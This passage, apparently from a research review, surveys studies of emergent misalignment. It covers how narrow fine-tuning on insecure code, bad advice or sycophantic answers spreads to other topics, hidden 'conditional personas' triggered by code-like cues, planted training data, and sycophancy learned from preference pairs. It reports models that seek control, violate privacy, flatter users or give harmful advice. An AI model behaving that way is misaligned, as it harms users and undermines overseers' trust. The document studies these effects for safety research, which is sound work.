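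*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that there is little evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment. In its experiments, a model's apparent resistance to becoming misaligned again after repair depended on the lengths of the training answers. Nadaf replies that the study compared successive stages of training and did not alter any activations. That is a fair defence of the removal and injection results, but many other findings about internal changes are correlations and remain open to the paper's objection.

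### Why the general solution is easier to learn

Even if a persona direction exists, training may not need to use it. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, but its behaviour normally changes in other areas too. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated why.

They first had to produce a model that had learned only the narrow task. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the general solution, so they added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other topics. In outline, the training minimised

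$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda D$$

where the first term is the usual loss on the bad advice, *D* measures how far the fine-tuned model's token probabilities on other topics differ from the original's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The measure *D* was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. With the penalty, the model could learn to give bad advice on the trained topic alone. The narrow solution therefore exists, and the model is able to represent it.

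The researchers then found that the general solution was more efficient than the other, meaning that a change of the same size reduced the loss on the training examples further. It was also more stable, meaning that small disturbances to what the model had learned damaged it less. The general direction also had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text, which suggests that it corresponds to a distinction the model already uses widely.

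The training data help explain the difference. To learn the general solution, the model only has to strengthen an existing tendency to give harmful answers. To learn the narrow one, it must also recognise medical questions and suppress the tendency everywhere else. Every training example is a medical question, so learning to make this distinction never lowers the ordinary loss.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a narrower solution without using a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several schedules for the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. No schedule produced a model that learned the examples equally well and was substantially less misaligned elsewhere. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. Adjusting the schedule alone is therefore unlikely to keep a lesson narrow.

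The efficiency argument should also apply to harmless stances, although these measurements cover only harmful advice. Training on two hundred market-friendly answers about economics does not penalise the model for taking a similar stance on other topics. If the model already has a representation of a market-friendly speaker, strengthening it may be the easiest way to fit those answers.

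## Which prompts the training reaches

The effect of fine-tuning varies widely between prompts, even if it strengthens a general tendency in the model. One model that Nadaf studied, trained on harmful advice, never gave misaligned answers to some questions but did so nearly half the time on others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues saw similar differences after training on insecure code. On a harmlessness scale from 0 to 100, their fine-tuned Qwen model scored 99 on a question about gender roles, 80 on one about making money quickly, and 74 when the money question asked for the answer in a template. The original model scored at least 97 on all three.

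A developer who could predict these differences would know which prompts to test first. Most of the evidence again comes from harmful training data.

### Distance from the training prompts

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, by Li, Dai, Wang and Tan, proposes a prediction that needs only the original model. The researchers record the model's activations on each training prompt at a middle layer and average them to find the centre of the training data. The distance of a new prompt *p* from that centre is

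$$d(p) = 1 - \frac{h_p \cdot \mu}{\lVert h_p \rVert \, \lVert \mu \rVert}$$

where *h*ₚ is the activation at the last token of the prompt and μ is the centre. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. In a toy model with two numbers per activation, suppose the centre is (3, 4). A prompt at (4, 3) has a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, and so a distance of 0.04. A prompt at (4, −3) has a similarity of zero and a distance of 1.

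To test the prediction, the researchers sampled 2,000 prompts that real users had sent to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. Many of these prompts leave no opening for a harmful answer. To filter those out, the researchers told a small model to be evil, had it answer every prompt, and kept the 822 prompts whose answers a judge scored above 50 out of 100 for evil. They then fine-tuned six models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, in 12 combinations of model and dataset.

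After training, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data in all 12 combinations. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. For the original models it was only −0.07, so the pattern came from the training rather than the prompts themselves.

The figure overstates how well a developer could predict the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. They also report the layer with the strongest correlation, although many other layers gave similar results. The judge's scores correlated at only 0.60 with a human's.

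The correlation also depends on how distance is measured. With straight-line distance, it changed sign for Gemma trained on insecure code. Gemma's activations on different prompts point in nearly the same direction but vary widely in length, so straight-line distance mostly measured differences in length.

The correlation between distance and harmfulness may also be partly due to how open-ended the prompts are. In the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data than restrictive ones such as translation requests, and they give the model more freedom to answer badly. Open-endedness was not as strongly related to distance from the insecure code, but distance still predicted harmfulness there.

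Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found that activations from before the fine-tune partly predict the fine-tuned model's harmlessness scores. They measured each test prompt's activation along 150 random directions and fitted a regression from these measurements to the scores. On prompts left out of the fit, the regression explained 22% to 52% of the variation, while a regression on shuffled scores explained none. Unlike the distance measure, the regression can't be used to forecast results for a new dataset, because fitting it requires scores from the fine-tuned model.

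Fine-tuning may bring back habits from pretraining that assistant training had suppressed, but that alone can't explain these results. If it did, the pretrained and fine-tuned models should answer the same questions badly, but the correlation between their scores was only about 0.3. Fine-tuning the same model on different datasets also affected different questions.

At a middle layer, a test prompt's overlap with the training prompts explained 84% of the variation in how closely its shift in activations matched theirs, while overlap with random directions explained 3%. At the final layer, overlap with the training prompts explained only 26%. These results come from one family of models trained with LoRA, whereas Li and colleagues retrained all the weights of models from several families.

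### The format of the examples

Two datasets can teach the same content but differ in how closely they resemble ordinary conversation. Li and colleagues tested this by rewriting bad medical advice and Woodruff's dataset of unpopular tastes as code, and insecure code as advice. In the original taste data, for example, a user asks what music the assistant likes, and it names out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite music, and the assistant writes one that returns the same sentence.

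Changing the format of the training examples reduced misalignment in every model and dataset tested, by 52.5% on average. The researchers conclude that examples in advice format have more effect because they resemble the conversational test questions.

However, the paper is unclear about the insecure code. According to its introduction, advice data cause more misalignment than code data, but its results describe drops after changes in either direction. That would mean insecure code lost some of its effect when it was rewritten as advice. If so, the rewriting may have weakened the examples in some other way, and the 52.5% would not measure the effect of format alone. The medical and taste data are firmer evidence, since both became less effective as their format grew less conversational.

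Examples written as user questions will probably affect a model's stance in chat more than the same views in another form. The ICML experiments on political stance fit this, since training on articles changed the model's answers less widely than training on conversations did.

### The same task on another topic

A prompt can resemble the training data in its subject or in what the user wants done. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the two by crossing three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks:

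- advice, where the user describes a situation and asks what to do
- tutoring, where the user asks for an explanation of how something works
- critique, where the user supplies a piece of writing to evaluate
- summarisation, where the user supplies a passage to shorten

Each of the 12 combinations has 4,100 training examples and 400 test prompts. Bad answers differ by task. The bad medical advice tells a user who feels better to stop taking an antidepressant without seeing a doctor. A bad financial summary turns a warning about holding too many of an employer's shares into a recommendation to do so. The Carnegie Mellon University researchers fine-tuned separate copies of three models on each combination and tested every copy on all 12.

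Misalignment spread more readily to the same task on another topic than to another task on the same topic. The training task also affected the overall spread far more than the training topic did. For OLMo-3-7B, the average rate of misaligned answers across all test prompts was 62.7% after training on tutoring, 52.3% after advice, 46.7% after critique and 24.2% after summarisation. When the researchers grouped the same models by training topic, the averages ranged only from 45.5% to 47.9%.

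The most detailed figures come from a related experiment, in which student models learned to match the token probabilities of misaligned teachers. The training answers looked harmless, but the students' misalignment spread across prompts in the same pattern as their teachers'. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from three Llama students.

| Teacher's training data | Medical advice | Finance advice | Finance critique | Medical summaries |
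|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 85.8 | 63.5 | 42.2 | 18.0 |
| Finance critique | 31.3 | 46.0 | 65.5 | 31.0 |
| Medical summaries | 26.2 | 18.8 | 6.5 | 30.8 |

The student of the medical-advice teacher was much more misaligned on finance advice than on medical summaries, so a shared task mattered more than a shared topic. Topic still had some effect, since the student of the finance-critique teacher was more misaligned on finance advice than on medical advice.

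The pattern also has exceptions. A Qwen student whose teacher was trained on medical tutoring gave misaligned answers to 74.8% of medical advice prompts but only 45.2% of finance tutoring prompts. Askin and colleagues found that advice and tutoring affect each other strongly, perhaps because both let the model tell the user what to do. Advice prompts may also be easier to answer badly, whatever the training data.

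To control for such differences, the researchers built an artificial language and trained a small model on it from scratch. A topic determines which sequences of tokens occur, and a task is a rule for choosing part of a sequence as the answer, such as its last element. Every task also has an alternative rule that stands in for misalignment, such as choosing the first element. After ten training steps on the alternative rule for one task and topic, the model's use of it rose by 84 to 93 percentage points on that task in all five topics, including one that had almost nothing in common with the trained topic. On the other five tasks, use of the alternative answers rose by between about zero and 78 points.

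The artificial test is clean, but its design favours transfer across topics. Each alternative rule, unlike a preference for markets, is tied to a particular task, so a model that learns the rule on one topic can use it for the same task on any other.

Bad behaviour also spread further across topics on tasks that the original model performed accurately than on tasks it performed poorly. Askin and colleagues suggest that when a model has learned a task well, it uses the same computations for every topic, so changing them for one topic changes them for all. This pattern is only suggestive because it is based on six tasks.

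In their political experiments, Graham and colleagues used open questions both for training and for many of their tests. These results suggest that the wide spread they found across topics could depend partly on the similarity of the tasks. A market-friendly model might show less of its slant when summarising an article about prisons than when answering a question about them, but the grid covers only harmful answers, so it can't establish this.

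### How much room a prompt leaves

Even within one task and topic, some prompts leave much more room than others for an answer that is coherent but clearly misaligned. Askin and colleagues call this room the prompt's "EM surface" (EM stands for emergent misalignment). It does not measure how much harm such an answer would do.

To test whether this matters, the researchers used 240 prompts covering 29 topics, with 60 for each task. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts and, without seeing any model's answers, labelled each one's EM surface (the room it leaves for a misaligned answer) low, medium or high. A prompt from a user who has had enough of her husband and asks what to do has a high EM surface. A tutoring question about how four-year-olds understand death has a medium one, and a request to check a grandmother's rules for cooking steak has a low one. After harmful fine-tuning, prompts with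 higher labels generally produced more misaligned answers in all three models.

The same idea should apply to ordinary stance. A question about the best tax system leaves more room for a market-friendly slant than a request to convert a date, so a small shift on the date request is weak evidence that the model's outlook has stayed the same. How much room a prompt leaves also depends on the stance, which is why the hobby prompts worked as a control for politics but not for credulity.

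A prompt can be close to the training data and still show no effect because any sensible answer to it would be harmless. Li and colleagues partly controlled for this by keeping only prompts that a model they had instructed to be evil had answered harmfully. A developer looking for the prompts most at risk would need to consider both how close a prompt is to the training data and how much room it leaves for a harmful answer.

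### Good answers spread more evenly

Corrective training followed a different pattern. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned each misaligned model again on good answers from a single combination of topic and task. Most combinations brought misalignment on the 240 broad prompts close to zero, whether or not the good answers matched the original bad ones.

A well-behaved teacher also had a strong effect. In one test, a misaligned Llama student was trained to match the original model's token probabilities on the harmful examples that had misaligned it. Its average rate of misaligned answers fell from 75.3% to 3.3%. The researchers suggest that correction may be easier because the models had already received extensive safety training, so the new examples only had to restore earlier behaviour. By analogy, returning a model to its usual stance may take less closely matched data than moving it away from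 that stance.

But the change can persist even when a model rarely shows it on broad prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Afterwards, the models could appear aligned on the standard questions but still give misaligned answers to prompts with cues from the code data. Developers checking whether corrective training has worked should therefore include prompts that resemble the original examples.

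### Whether one persona can explain the pattern

Li and colleagues argue that these differences between prompts are hard to explain if narrow training only gives the model an evil persona. A single persona should also produce similar internal directions in models trained on different data, but the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code are almost unrelated. Format alone can produce much of this difference. When the researchers rewrote the medical advice as code, the directions for the two versions had a similarity of only 0.46. The similarity between medical advice and unpopular tastes fell from 0.80 to −0.12 when the tastes were rewritten as code.

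They then removed directions from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, while it answered the standard questions.

| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own misalignment direction | 1.30% |
| The direction from a model trained on insecure code | 15.28% |

Removing the insecure-code direction more than tripled misalignment. If both models had acquired the same persona along the same direction, removing either direction should have reduced misalignment.

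This is good evidence that the direction taken from one model is not a general switch for misalignment. It is weaker evidence against a shared persona because, as Haseeb and Tahir caution, such a direction can also capture differences in content or style. A model trained on insecure code sometimes answers ordinary questions in code, so its direction could partly represent format. The test also has no random direction for comparison and covers only one pair of models.

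Li and colleagues also compare fine-tuning with prompting. On the unfiltered set of 2,000 prompts, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75 across four models trained on insecure code. It averaged −0.08 when the researchers instead told the original models to be evil, and +0.43 when they put eight examples of evil answers in the prompt. They conclude that fine-tuning does something different from switching on a general evil persona.

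The averages hide large differences between models. Under the evil instruction, the correlation was −0.66 for Olmo, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 for Gemma. There is also little reason to expect that telling a model to be evil everywhere would have more effect near a set of coding prompts it has never trained on. The comparison is therefore evidence against a persona that is equally active on every prompt, but it doesn't rule out one that some prompts activate more than others.

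Other results count against a uniform persona. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six harmful datasets. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved harmfully but identified as aligned AI systems. The type of harm also varies with the training data. Domingues and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, whereas those trained on wrong advice tend to recommend harmful actions.

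A persona that is active on some prompts and not others could account for much of this. In the Bayesian formula for the inference account, the starting probability of a persona, *P*(*k*), is the same for every prompt. If this probability depends on the prompt, as *P*(*k* | *x*), training on coding requests could raise the probability of a harmful persona much more for requests the model represents similarly than for others. A prompt's distance from the training requests in the model's representations would then predict whether the persona appears.

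Dubiński and colleagues provide the most direct support. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they changed the road trip in a question about being bored to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. In another experiment, a model trained on one part insecure code to four parts ordinary chat gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, and less than 0.4% of the time without that prompt. The researchers describe such models as having "conditional personas".

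The causal evidence from Nadaf is compatible with this explanation. Removing the persona subspace during training worked on every group of questions. Adding the subspace to the original model, regardless of the prompt, produced more misalignment than fine-tuning did on seven of the eight standard questions. Fine-tuning may have only partly activated the persona on those questions, or the added subspace may have had a stronger effect because more of it was applied.

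The reconciliation is plausible for advice data but unproven for code. Nadaf's removal experiment and Haseeb and Tahir's finding of shared attention heads both come from models trained on advice, while Li and colleagues' conflicting directions come from models trained on code. The persona subspaces Nadaf found in the original model overlap between advice and code, so a fine-tune on insecure code could use them, but the overlap does not show that it does.

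If any feature of a prompt can switch a persona on or off, the persona explanation fits almost any pattern of results. It becomes testable when it predicts which prompts will activate the persona. In a model trained on insecure code, researchers could measure how strongly each prompt activates the persona direction and check whether activation falls as prompts become less like the training data. They could then remove the direction to see whether the harmful answers disappear.

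## How many examples it takes

Researchers have shaped a model's stance with as few as 16 examples and as many as 260,000. These experiments also differ in the model, the learning rate and the stance, so their counts are a poor guide to how many examples a new stance needs. Experiments that vary only the amount of data are more informative, but there are few.

### Examples, tokens and updates

The size of a dataset can mean the number of distinct examples, the number of tokens in them, or the number of weight updates that training makes with them. If a dataset has *N* examples, training makes *E* passes through it, and the model processes *B* examples before each update (the batch size), the number of updates is

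$$U = E \times \lceil N/B \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Four passes through 200 examples at a batch size of 1 give 800 updates. One pass through 12,000 transcripts at a batch size of 32 gives 375. The larger dataset has 60 times as many distinct examples but produces fewer than half as many updates. Each of its updates averages over 32 transcripts, so it mostly reflects what they have in common, while an update from a single example also reflects that example's topic and wording. Updates also differ in size, depending on the learning rate.

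Datasets with the same token count can also differ in how many examples they contain. Three million tokens could be 10,000 answers of 300 tokens or 1,000 answers of 3,000. A long answer gives the model more to learn from, but much of a market-friendly answer about taxation is technical prose that a balanced answer would also contain.

In their original work on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000 or 6,000 examples of insecure code, with more passes through the smaller sets so that every model had the same number of updates. Models trained on fewer distinct examples were less misaligned, so repeating a small set did not have the same effect as using a larger one. This may be because a model can memorise a few hundred answers without changing much else.

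### Early results with 80 and 1,000 examples

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, on 80 questions and answers. A professional writer wrote the answers to fit positions the researchers had already set out, such as that beauty is subjective. Seventy of the questions covered broad topics such as history and science, and the other ten were aimed at subjects on which the model had done badly. Training went through the dataset twice in batches of four, for a total of 40 updates. According to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), the dataset was about 120 kilobytes, roughly a five-millionth of GPT-3's training text.

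Human raters scored from 1 to 5 how well new answers matched the intended positions. The fine-tuned models scored higher than the originals, and the gain grew with model size, from 125 million to 175 billion weights. Only six of the 40 test questions resembled a training question, so the models had generalised. When asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, the original model said yes, while the fine-tuned one said there were no moral or ethical grounds for them.

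The average rating rose from 3.04 to 4.23 on relationships but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. Eighty examples could clearly raise the average without making the model take the intended position every time.

Solaiman and Dennison chose their dataset size after pilot runs in which measures of punctuation, answer length and whether the model answered the question levelled off at about 60 examples. So 60 is an estimate of how many examples a model needs to learn a format, not a value. They also suggested that larger models would need fewer examples, but they had varied only model size, not the number of examples.

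The control models, trained on 100 passages of encyclopaedic and other high-quality text, scored between the original and fine-tuned models on an automatic measure of toxicity. Because these passages were not questions and answers, some of the fine-tuned models' advantage could have come from learning to answer questions in a measured style, whatever positions the answers took.

Zhou and colleagues made a similar case for general assistant behaviour in *LIMA* (2023). They turned a pretrained model with 65 billion weights into a capable assistant using 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Training a smaller model on 32,000 answers from one question-and-answer site, rather than 2,000, did not improve the rated quality of its replies. They concluded that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that a small dataset can teach it which style to use.

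Both studies started from models that lacked today's standard assistant training, so the examples also had to teach the model to behave like an assistant. Developers now usually start from a finished assistant and can use the examples mainly to teach stance. Later researchers also began to look for unintended changes. Solaiman and Dennison welcomed the effect of 80 answers on unfamiliar questions. Graham and colleagues' sets of 50 to 200 answers generalised about as far, but also changed views that a developer might have wanted to keep.

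### Two to three dozen political answers

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, used some of the smallest training sets. They built two to three dozen instruction pairs from a psychological scale of social and economic conservatism. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on liberal answers and another on conservative ones, with each answer one or two sentences long. They did the same with a small Llama model.

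The researchers then presented 105 political statements to each model 105 times. Another language model classified every reply as agreement, disagreement or a refusal to take a position.

| Model | Original | After liberal training | After conservative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, replies that took no position | 92.55% | 0.42% | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, replies that took no position | 55.02% | 3.54% | 12.56% |

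Fine-tuning on a few dozen short answers almost eliminated GPT-3.5's reluctance to take sides. The fine-tuned models also leaned in the intended directions when they answered. But the test statements covered the same kinds of subject as the scale used to create the training data, including abortion, welfare and patriotism, so the experiment does not show how far the stance spread. A model trained to give firm answers about food might also have become readier to take political positions, but Wachter and colleagues did not include one as a control.

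The example counts are also misleading without the number of passes. The liberal Llama model was trained on 16 pairs and the conservative one on 33, with 20 passes over each set. The table compares these runs with the others whose settings are known, including the two used in the arithmetic above.

| Training run | Distinct examples | Passes | Batch size | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal Llama | 16 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
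| Conservative Llama | 33 | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| Largest GPT-3, values dataset | 80 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| 200 answers | 200 | 4 | 1 | 800 |
| 12,000 transcripts | 12,000 | 1 | 32 | 375 |

The conservative Llama model was trained with twice as many examples and updates as the liberal one, yet it declined to take a position more than three times as often. Some stances are probably harder to teach a given model than others, although one set of examples may also have been worded more strongly than the other.

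### Changing the amount within one design

The most systematic evidence comes from Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*. They trained five open-weight models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and on sycophantic answers about law or medicine. They varied the learning rate for every model. For Qwen2.5-14B, they also varied the number of examples (2,048 to 6,144), the number of passes through the data (one to three), and the batch size. They measured how often each model showed the trained behaviour on the trained topic and on other topics.

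The two rates were closely related, whatever the settings. The relation is approximately

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

where Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0 and a rate of 90% becomes 1.28. The numbers α and β describe one pair of topics. With invented values of −0.6 and 0.6, a model that gives unsafe advice 10% of the time on the trained topic does so 9% of the time on the other topic. If the first rate rises to 50%, the second reaches 27%, and at 90% it reaches 57%.

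When models were trained on medicine and tested on do-it-yourself advice, this line explained 97% of the variation across models and settings. Changing the dataset size, the number of passes or the learning rate mostly moved a model along the line. More training therefore strengthens both the behaviour and its spread to other topics. If this holds for ordinary stances, a developer who trains all of a model's layers cannot teach a stance thoroughly without affecting neighbouring topics, whatever the dataset size.

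The same result shows that the effect of a given number of examples depends heavily on the learning rate. Mukherjee and colleagues' standard setting was one pass through 2,048 examples, and they tried learning rates from 0.00000001 to 0.01. At the lowest rates, this training barely changes a model, while suitable higher rates can make the trained behaviour dominant.

Models trained to agree with users about law were about as sycophantic on finance, security and sport as on law. Similar prompts may have helped the sycophancy spread. In the training examples, users state a mistaken belief, and all the sycophancy data came from one source, so the models were probably doing the same task on each topic.

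The line gives useful but imprecise forecasts. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted the results of a model they had left out of the calculation, they were typically off by about 10 percentage points. Their smallest dataset was ten times the size of Graham and colleagues' largest economics set, so the experiment does not show what happens between 20 examples and 2,000.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the narrow task before broad misalignment appears, and that stopping early usually avoids the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the task performance. This suggests a separate, later threshold for spread to other topics, but a gradual increase can look the same, because behaviour on other topics lags behind behaviour on the trained one and a strict test will miss it while it is rare. Mukherjee and colleagues scored the same 547,156 answers in two ways. Their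 own judge marked 25.4% as unsafe, and the usual emergent misalignment criteria marked 4.3%. Part of any apparent threshold may therefore come from the scoring.

The choice of model also matters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, although Turner and colleagues had produced it in much smaller models with their bad-advice data.

Models do not always learn more from extra passes over the training data. In some runs by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, the training loss dropped quickly and then levelled off, and warmth scores in Ibrahim and colleagues' study flattened after two passes. Because misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as the loss fell, the loss is a better guide to how much a model has learned than the number of updates.

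Researchers who want a strong effect tend to avoid small datasets. Domingues and colleagues required at least 4,000 examples in each of their benchmark's datasets, so that a weak result would be less likely to reflect a lack of data. This precaution is sensible, but it means the benchmark cannot show how small a harmful dataset can be.

### Why examples are not equal doses

Real datasets often have a slant in only some of their answers. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers (1,500) were bad. With insecure code, it took 75% (4,500). The good answers in such a mixture counteract the bad ones, so these figures do not show how many bad answers would be enough alone.

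Staying below these shares of bad data does not guarantee safety. Wang and colleagues point to earlier work in which much smaller shares of deliberately planted data changed a model's behaviour. The standard questions can also miss changes at lower shares. They missed the rise in the persona feature at 5% bad data and the poisonous recipes in Dubiński and colleagues' study.

Individual examples also differ in their effect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), researchers removed a fifth of the harmful examples from a training set. Depending on which fifth they removed, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 5 percentage points or rose by 10. A developer who halves a dataset to weaken its side effects could therefore strengthen them.

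Preference training gives the clearest case of the same number of examples having different effects. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo-3-7B, a model with published training data, abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% after training on about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers found no pair in which the preferred answer gave in to a mistaken user.

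Most of the pairs came from two sets of 125,000. In one, a large model wrote every preferred answer and a small model every rejected one, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on this set alone raised sycophancy more than training on all the data. In the other set, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from the output of 23 models, and training on it raised sycophancy less than half as much as training on all the data. Blank and colleagues also swapped the labels in the first set, making the small model's answers the preferred ones. The sycophancy rate was 35% with the original labels and 0.6% with the swapped ones, although the number of examples and their text were the same.

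Each pair carries only a faint sycophantic signal, and that signal is spread throughout the data. Blank and colleagues used a method for tracing behaviour to training examples, but removing up to 60,000 of the pairs it identified reduced sycophancy only slightly. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as training on the pairs, because it leaves out the contrast with the rejected answers.

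By contrast, each of Wachter and colleagues' political answers openly states the position it is meant to teach. This difference probably explains much of why some fine-tunes need dozens of examples and others need hundreds of thousands. The number needed depends on how clearly each answer differs from what the model would otherwise have written.

### Removing a stance

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure-code examples and trained it further on secure code. According to OpenAI's summary, it took 120 examples, in 30 updates of four, to bring misalignment down to zero. The paper gives slightly different counts, up to 200. Correct health advice, which has nothing to do with programming, worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned after 35 updates.

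Correction thus took between a thirtieth and a fiftieth as many examples as the original training. The ratio exaggerates the difference, because 6,000 was the size of the available dataset and fewer examples would have been enough to produce misalignment. The measure also covered only broad misalignment. After correction with health advice, the model still wrote insecure code more often than after correction with secure code. Some other kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 updates (720 examples at the same batch size). The misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues brought out with code-like prompts had survived far more corrective training.

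Askin and colleagues' suggestion that correction only restores earlier behaviour cannot be the full explanation, because Wachter and colleagues used a few dozen answers to move GPT-3.5 the other way. Those answers removed a reluctance to take sides that such training had probably produced. A few examples may be enough to change a model in either direction when it can already produce the new behaviour readily and the examples only have to make that behaviour usual.

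There is no controlled estimate of how many examples it takes to remove an ordinary stance. A researcher could get one by training a model on market-friendly answers until its views on crime shift, then on balanced answers until they shift back, and counting the examples used at each stage.

### Three thresholds for enough

How many examples a developer needs depends on the goal. Visibly shifting a model's answers to prompts like the training examples takes the least data. In the political and values experiments, 16 to 80 examples were enough, as long as the answers stated their positions clearly.

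Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 50 to 200 answers has produced a measurable shift on other topics. The minimum could be lower, because Graham and colleagues did not shrink each dataset until the effect disappeared. If Mukherjee and colleagues' line extends to such small datasets, spread to other topics may have no separate minimum. A developer would then find some shift elsewhere whenever the trained behaviour was strong enough and the test sensitive enough.

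A model behaves reliably if it follows the response policy on nearly every relevant prompt, including reworded questions and conversations in which the user objects. On the evidence reported, none of the models trained on small datasets meets that standard. The conservative Llama model still avoided one political statement in eight, and the values-trained GPT-3 scored well below the top rating on several subjects.

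Showing that a model is reliable also takes many test answers. If a model fails 1% of the time, the chance of no failures in 300 independent answers is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A developer therefore needs roughly 300 answers without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%. That may be more answers than the training set contains. Solaiman and Dennison tested each model on 120 answers, so even a perfect result would have ruled out only failure rates above about 2.5%.

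Training-set sizes used in practice give a rough guide to scale. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) compiles the sizes for 1,449 methods that automated researchers devised to correct known faults in models. The median was about 300 examples for social bias, between 430 and 470 for sycophancy, 1,000 for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and 2,800 for hallucination. Within each fault, methods that used more data did not perform better. The sizes come from an automatic search of the methods' write-ups and record what the automated researchers chose to use, so the medians do not establish how many examples are necessary or sufficient.

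There is no controlled estimate of how many examples it takes to make a conversational stance reliable. Getting one would require training copies of the same model on, say, 25, 100, 400 and 1,600 answers with the same stance, once with equal passes over the data and once with equal numbers of updates. Every copy would then be tested on similar prompts, distant topics and user pushback. A developer can run a smaller version by training on a quarter, a half and all of a dataset. More examples are likely to help if the failure rate is still falling between the last two runs, but if it has stopped falling, more answers of the same kind probably won't.

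## How variety and explanation in the examples affect generalisation

When more answers of the same kind stop improving a model, a developer can add examples that show the response policy in more varied situations. The developer can also explain the policy, in the answers themselves or in documents that the model trains on first. Both changes help specify which policy the model should learn, because a set of examples usually fits several policies.

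### Identical examples, different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same conversations and produced models with different values. In the conversations, an assistant says which cheeses it prefers, such as cream cheese over Brie. A person might have these preferences because they like affordable things, because they like American things, or just because they like cream cheese.

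The copies differed only in an earlier stage of training, when each was trained on generated documents about a different model spec, a developer's written description of how a model should behave. One spec attributed the cheese preferences to valuing affordability, and the other to an attachment to America. The researchers call this stage model spec midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

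After the cheese examples, the model with the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The model with the American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

Bayes' rule shows why the examples could not decide between the two values. For two policies *A* and *B* and a set of examples *D*,

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}$$

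If both policies make the cheese answers equally likely, the last fraction is 1, and the odds stay the same however many such examples the model sees. Suppose the documents have made affordability nine times as likely as attachment to America, to use an invented figure. After a thousand cheese examples, it is still nine times as likely. A single example would change the odds if the assistant preferred a cheap French cheese to an expensive American one, or gave price as its reason.

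Models trained on the documents without the cheese examples showed the intended values less strongly, so the examples still had an effect. By the same reasoning, the examples favour both values over the habits of an ordinary assistant, which has no cheese preferences.

The documents explained the cheese preferences directly, so the result does not show that any text praising low prices would have worked. But the experiment is about tastes and opinions, which makes it closer to conversational stance than most work on harmful behaviour.

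The market-friendly economics answers are similarly ambiguous, since either a free-market economist or a conservative professor could have written them. A question about immigration might separate the two, because the economist could argue for open borders and the professor against them. Graham and colleagues told Claude to avoid culture-war topics, which ruled out many such questions. Removing controversial subjects makes a dataset look more neutral, but it can also remove the examples that would show where the policy stops applying.

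### Refusals with and without reasons

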